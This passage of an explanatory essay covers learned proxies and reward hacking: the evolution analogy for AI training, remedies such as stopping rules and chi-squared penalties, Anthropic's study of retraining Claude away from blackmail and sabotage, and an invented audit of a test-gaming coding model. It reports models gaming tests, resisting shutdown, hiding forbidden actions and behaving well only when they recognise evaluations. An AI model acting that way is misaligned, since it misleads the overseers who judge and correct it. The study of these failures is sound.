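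*When parental care hurts* (2025) reports that evolutionary social scientists now largely agree that modern parenting is maladaptive in this sense. It follows the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues, who argue that parental psychology evolved when children took few resources to raise, education brought little reward and many children died. All three conditions have since reversed. The Swedish results fit this account well, since the extra investment led to better marks and higher incomes but not to more grandchildren. The parents may still have chosen well by their own standards, because most parents would rather have two thriving children than six struggling ones, even if this makes their genes less common.

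Little is known about how much art reduces the number of children people have. An evening at the theatre takes time and money, but few people would have another child if they stopped going. Tekofsky suggests that the sense of beauty also helps people recognize healthy mates and good places to live. Screen entertainment probably reduces the number of children more than art does, because it takes up more time and can replace time with other people.

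Compared with the best possible result for fitness, people lose the most because almost nobody longs to donate sperm or eggs. Neither was possible when human desires evolved. dynomight concludes that evolution mostly failed at breaking fitness down into smaller goals but did rather well at making people care about those goals.

### Whether AI training works like evolution

Even a clear verdict on humans would be weak evidence about AI if evolution and AI training work too differently. Quintin Pope makes this objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Natural selection can change only the genome, which sets up a brain and its reward system. The brain then learns for a lifetime. At two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, all between one small evolutionary step and the next. AI training usually has no outer process like natural selection.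 Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whatever direction improves its score, so it acts directly on the system whose behaviour matters.

Pope also denies that modern people are an old system in a new environment. Someone born today learns everything in today's world, so a modern human and an ancient one are more like two separate training runs. This is a good point, and it changes the diagnosis. If the inherited reward system stayed the same while the world changed, then people who enjoy sweets and protected sex are getting what their rewards favour, which looks more like reward hacking than goal misgeneralization.

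In a reply under Soares's post, James Payor argues that gradient descent, like evolution, doesn't act on values directly. It makes whatever small changes improve the results, however the system gets them, so it can also produce a messy mix of motives. Payor adds that ancient people did have ideas close to fitness, such as the power of one's family or a multitude of descendants. Pope answers that people do tend to value those older ideas more than fitness itself, as expected if a system can learn to value only what it has a concept of. On this account, modern AI systems have an advantage over early humans because they learn about human values during training.

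Human evolution is a weak basis for forecasting what gradient descent will produce, because it is a single example and the two processes differ in known ways. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two fictional debaters, argues that evolution is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent don't affect the lesson.

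Barnett and colleagues responded to the 2025 book along the same lines as Pope. They point out that a genome holds far less information than a brain, and none of what the brain learns, so selection can shape motives only coarsely. They consider human learning a better comparison for gradient descent. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, another reply to the book, compares training to selective breeding. A breeder picks the traits to encourage and can stop breeding from animals that turn out badly, which is closer to what AI developers do.

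These objections seriously weaken the human case as evidence of how far an AI's goals will drift, but they don't show that gradient descent avoids learned proxies. The slogan that you get what you train for is too strong. The mouse that kept running to the corner of its maze learned by gradient descent, with no outer level of evolution, and thousands of counterexamples didn't reliably correct it. Direct experiments like this are better evidence about AI than birth rates are, whether they suggest that goals will drift or that they won't.

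In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope notes that our ancestors never encountered ice cream, so selection had no chance to act against a taste for it. By contrast, developers can penalize an AI for an unwanted behaviour as soon as they see it, but only if they recognize it as unwanted.

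## Match the remedy to the kind of proxy

A team that finds a learned proxy doesn't always need to remove it. Retraining costs money and can replace a proxy the team understands with one it doesn't.

If the proxy is harmless, the team can leave it alone but should write down why. For the robot that wipes clean desks, the reasons were that it works at night, has power to spare and is near nothing breakable. The team should check again whenever one of these conditions changes or the system gets further training. A change in the system can make a proxy harmful even if its surroundings stay the same, as happened with the spider mites' preference for cucumber when the mites changed.

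If the proxy wastes resources, a cap may be enough. When a robot with a ten-hour battery needs four hours for mopping, a six-hour limit on polishing leaves enough battery to mop, without retraining. This works only if the team can measure what the proxy uses up. The system may also turn to something uncapped, as when a coding agent with a limit on the number of tests it writes might write longer ones. A cap also does little when the damage starts at once, as it did for the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres.

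If pursuing the proxy lowers performance on the target, the team should retrain the system or withdraw it. It should withdraw the system first when the damage is lasting, as it was for the agent that cut down its forest. If the reward was correct, retraining needs more situations that separate the proxy from the target, and minimax regret is one way to find them. If the reward was wrong, the team has to correct it or limit how hard training optimizes it. Telling a model during training that a hack is acceptable can limit wider misconduct, but the model still learns the hack.

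### Change the proxy, or stop when things get worse

Neth discusses a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed for their robot, which drained every attribute that its fixed proxy left out. The designers keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and hold everything else constant. Sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of the shared allowance, so the robot moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. If Compactness holds, the process converges on the best feasible state.

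The recommendation platform from earlier shows how this works. It started at (1, 1, 7, 7) for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility was the sum of the four, and their squares could add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivity at the start, and the other two have the lowest. A simplified version needs only two proxies:

1. Maximize revenue plus well-being and hold the other two constant. The platform moves to (5, 1, 7, 5), and utility rises from 16 to 18.
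2. Maximize engagement quality plus diversity. The platform moves to (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 20, the highest possible.

The fixed proxy of revenue and engagement quality ended at 14.1.

Neth objects that the designers must measure every attribute, hold constant the ones the proxy omits, and know how much each contributes to the target. Designers who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once can help, but they may all omit the same attribute.

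Neth also considers a rule that requires less knowledge, since the team needs to know only whether the target is rising or falling. The team optimizes the best proxy it has, stops if the target starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and begins again. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because the target may fall from the first step.

The rule can also fail if damage takes time to show. If well-being on the platform falls by 2 points a week and surveys take six weeks to detect it, well-being will have fallen by 12 points before anyone stops the system. If the fall has another cause, such as a natural disaster, stopping would give up a useful system. The rule also depends on people being able to switch the system off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Karwowski and colleagues'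 stopping rule works without anyone observing the target, but it requires a limit on how far the true reward's direction can differ from the proxy's.

### Stay close to behaviour that already works

Another remedy is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It counts a reward as a proxy only if that reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

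The correlation requirement excludes a reward that is the opposite of the true one. Optimizing it would do harm, but it was never a reasonable proxy. Under the comparison with the base policy, a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it is still an improvement.

In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently, so the original correlation was no evidence of what would happen if cars did.

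Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm such a change can do. Let p be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and g its gain in true reward. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

g ≥ (p − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of each situation-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, averaged over the pairs the new policy produces, minus 1.

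Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the lower bound is −0.43, so the true reward may have fallen. To keep χ² small, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward during training. They set λ to the proxy reward's standard deviation under the base policy multiplied by √(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

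This differs in two ways from the usual KL penalty on a model's choice of actions. First, it accounts for where the actions lead. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Second, χ² grows much faster when a policy makes rare events common. If an event's frequency rises from 1% to 50%, the KL divergence is 1.6 and χ² is 24. If the frequency starts at 0.01% instead, the KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is about 2,500.

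The second difference closes a loophole that Kwa and colleagues found. In the earlier example, a model that gave a vastly overrated answer once in 1,000 times had a KL divergence of only about 0.035, but its χ² is nearly 5 trillion. With λ = 1, as in that example, the penalty would be about 2.2 million for a gain of about 1,500.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better in every row.

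| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

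The penalty turned a loss into a gain in all five cases. In the glucose simulation, the penalized policy achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11%. The usual KL penalty brought no real improvement in either simulation.

The table reports results for the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A team that can't measure its target couldn't choose it this way. The proof also requires the base policy to do, at least occasionally, everything the new policy does, so the limit doesn't apply if a system finds something the base policy never does.

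### Train against every target the proxy might stand for

Many possible targets have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a system to do as well as possible on whichever of them is worst for it. They derive an exact formula for the worst case. In the notation above, the true gain is at least

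r·p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

For the earlier examples, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.19 and −0.40 instead of −0.43. Both limits are positive exactly when χ² is less than p²/(1 − r²), so the new formula gives a better estimate of the guaranteed gain but doesn't guarantee a gain in any additional cases.

Liu and colleagues also developed a version for targets that are weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. It shows which features the worst-case target would emphasize, so a team can see where its policy is most vulnerable.

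In the same five environments, the new method always beat the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' method did worse than the base policy in the pandemic simulation (−12.84 against −12.01), but earned more true reward than the new method in the traffic, tomato and chatbot environments. Preparing for the worst possible target can reduce true reward when the actual target is less adverse.

The results depended heavily on the value of r used in training. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of the environments, and no single value worked in all of them. The new method beat the base policy in traffic only at 0.3 and 0.4, and in the pandemic and glucose simulations only at 0.7 and above. In the tomato environment it scored 8.24 at 0.4 but 0.16 at 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. A low r is supposed to be the cautious choice, but training with one often produced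 a policy worse than the base policy.

In this search, the formula never guaranteed an improvement. The base policy's worst-case score is zero by construction, and every policy trained with the new method had a worst-case score below zero. Some of them still did much better on the actual target.

One way to estimate r is to have experts score a sample of the base policy's behaviour. With 100 scored actions and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end to be more cautious.

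### Discount rewards that people disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the appeal of options whose value is uncertain. The agent chooses the option with the highest

value / (1 + λ(α·σₘ + β·σₕ)),

where σₘ measures disagreement among several value estimates inside the agent, σₕ measures disagreement among human raters, and λ, α and β set how much each matters. In the experiments, λ was 2 and the other two were ½, so each unit of disagreement added 1 to the denominator. Suppose a trap appears to be worth 4, with a disagreement of 1 from each source. Its score is 4/3, or about 1.33. An ordinary option worth 2, with disagreements of 0.1, scores 1.67, so the agent chooses it over the trap.

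Singha tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal and three traps that gave a high proxy reward. Over the last 100 episodes, the new agent visited the traps 94% less often than a standard agent (274 times versus about 4,290). On a smaller grid with one trap, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the trap or the goal would also score −4.0, so the new agent may have avoided the trap without completing the task. But its proxy return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal, so the result is hard to interpret.

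The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where people or value estimates disagree most. Singha built this into the experiment by making one simulated rater five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the results show that discounting can work if the assumption holds, but they don't show that it usually holds. If everyone had valued the trap at 4, with disagreements of only 0.1, it would have scored 3.33 and the agent would have chosen it. Raters who all prefer longer answers would create the same problem. The formula also makes options with negative values look better when disagreements are large. For example, an option worth −4 can score −1.33.

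### Retraining that carries over to new situations

Retraining may remove a behaviour only from situations like those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

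| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, with the model declining to misbehave | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it, but training on them matched the best result from training on test-like cases, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus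 4.5 in situations far from that training.

The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They found that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Documents about misaligned AI affected a model's behaviour in similar settings, but the effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned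 AI.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey also wrote that safety work increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly to anticipate how training will affect alignment. Kutasov and colleagues' successes came from experiments on older models, so explaining the reasons may not be enough for a team's own system.

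A team can check a retrained system by testing it on kinds of situations that were left out of the retraining. This evidence is still indirect, and Anthropic cautions that automated alignment audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

### An invented audit

The following figures are invented. A company trains a coding model to write programs that pass automatic tests, but its target is programs that work correctly. It checks the model on 1,000 tasks at three points. Every correct program passes the tests, but so do some incorrect ones.

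| | Passes the tests | Correct | Passes but incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 600 | 580 | 20 |
| After training | 900 | 640 | 260 |
| After more training | 960 | 540 | 420 |

The model learns to pass tests, which is a proxy for writing correct programs. After training, it writes 60 more correct programs than it did before training, so by this measure the proxy is harmless. After more training, it writes 40 fewer than it did before any training, so the proxy now trades off against the target.

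The last model writes the fewest correct programs of the three, but a judge who saw only the passes (600, 900 and 960) would conclude that the company should release it. The judge would think that both rounds had helped, and that the second had helped less because the model was close to its limit.

Whether the middle model is better than the first also depends on how much harm an incorrect program does. An engineer can fix a program that fails the tests, but one that passes may go into use. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and an incorrect one that passes is worth −c. The first model is then worth 580 − 20c and the middle model 640 − 260c, so the middle model is better only if c is less than ¼. If c is greater than ¼, training had already made the model worse by the end of the first round.

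The company should withdraw the last model. If errors do little harm, it can keep the middle model, stop optimizing against these tests, and write new ones that the model doesn't have access to. If errors do serious harm, it should go back to the first model while it improves the tests.

The company can notice the problem by reviewing a sample of programs. If engineers checked 100 randomly chosen passing programs from each model, they would expect to find about 3, 29 and 44 incorrect ones. They should also compare the models task by task, because the middle model's net gain of 60 might consist of 160 tasks that it newly gets right and 100 that it now gets wrong, and those 100 might be the ones customers depend on.

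### How the verdict can be wrong

The same company could reach the wrong conclusion in several ways:

- The audit has no distinguishing cases. If it used only tasks whose tests catch every error, passes and correct programs would match, and all three models would look honest.
- The baseline is wrong. Compared with an old model that gets 500 tasks right, the last model seems to be an improvement of 40. But if the company's engineers would otherwise have written the programs and got 700 right, even the middle model is a step down.
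- The audit applies too little pressure. An audit after the first round is no evidence that a second round will be safe. An audit of one program per task can also miss errors that appear when the finished product writes 50 programs and keeps one that passes.
- The model behaves differently because it suspects a test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, but it had recognized that they were tests.

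Because more test tasks of the same kind won't solve the last problem, the company could review a random sample of programs the model wrote for real customers and compare their error rate with the audit's. If the rate is much higher in real use, the audit has missed something, though the reason may be that customers' tasks are harder, not that the model recognized the test.
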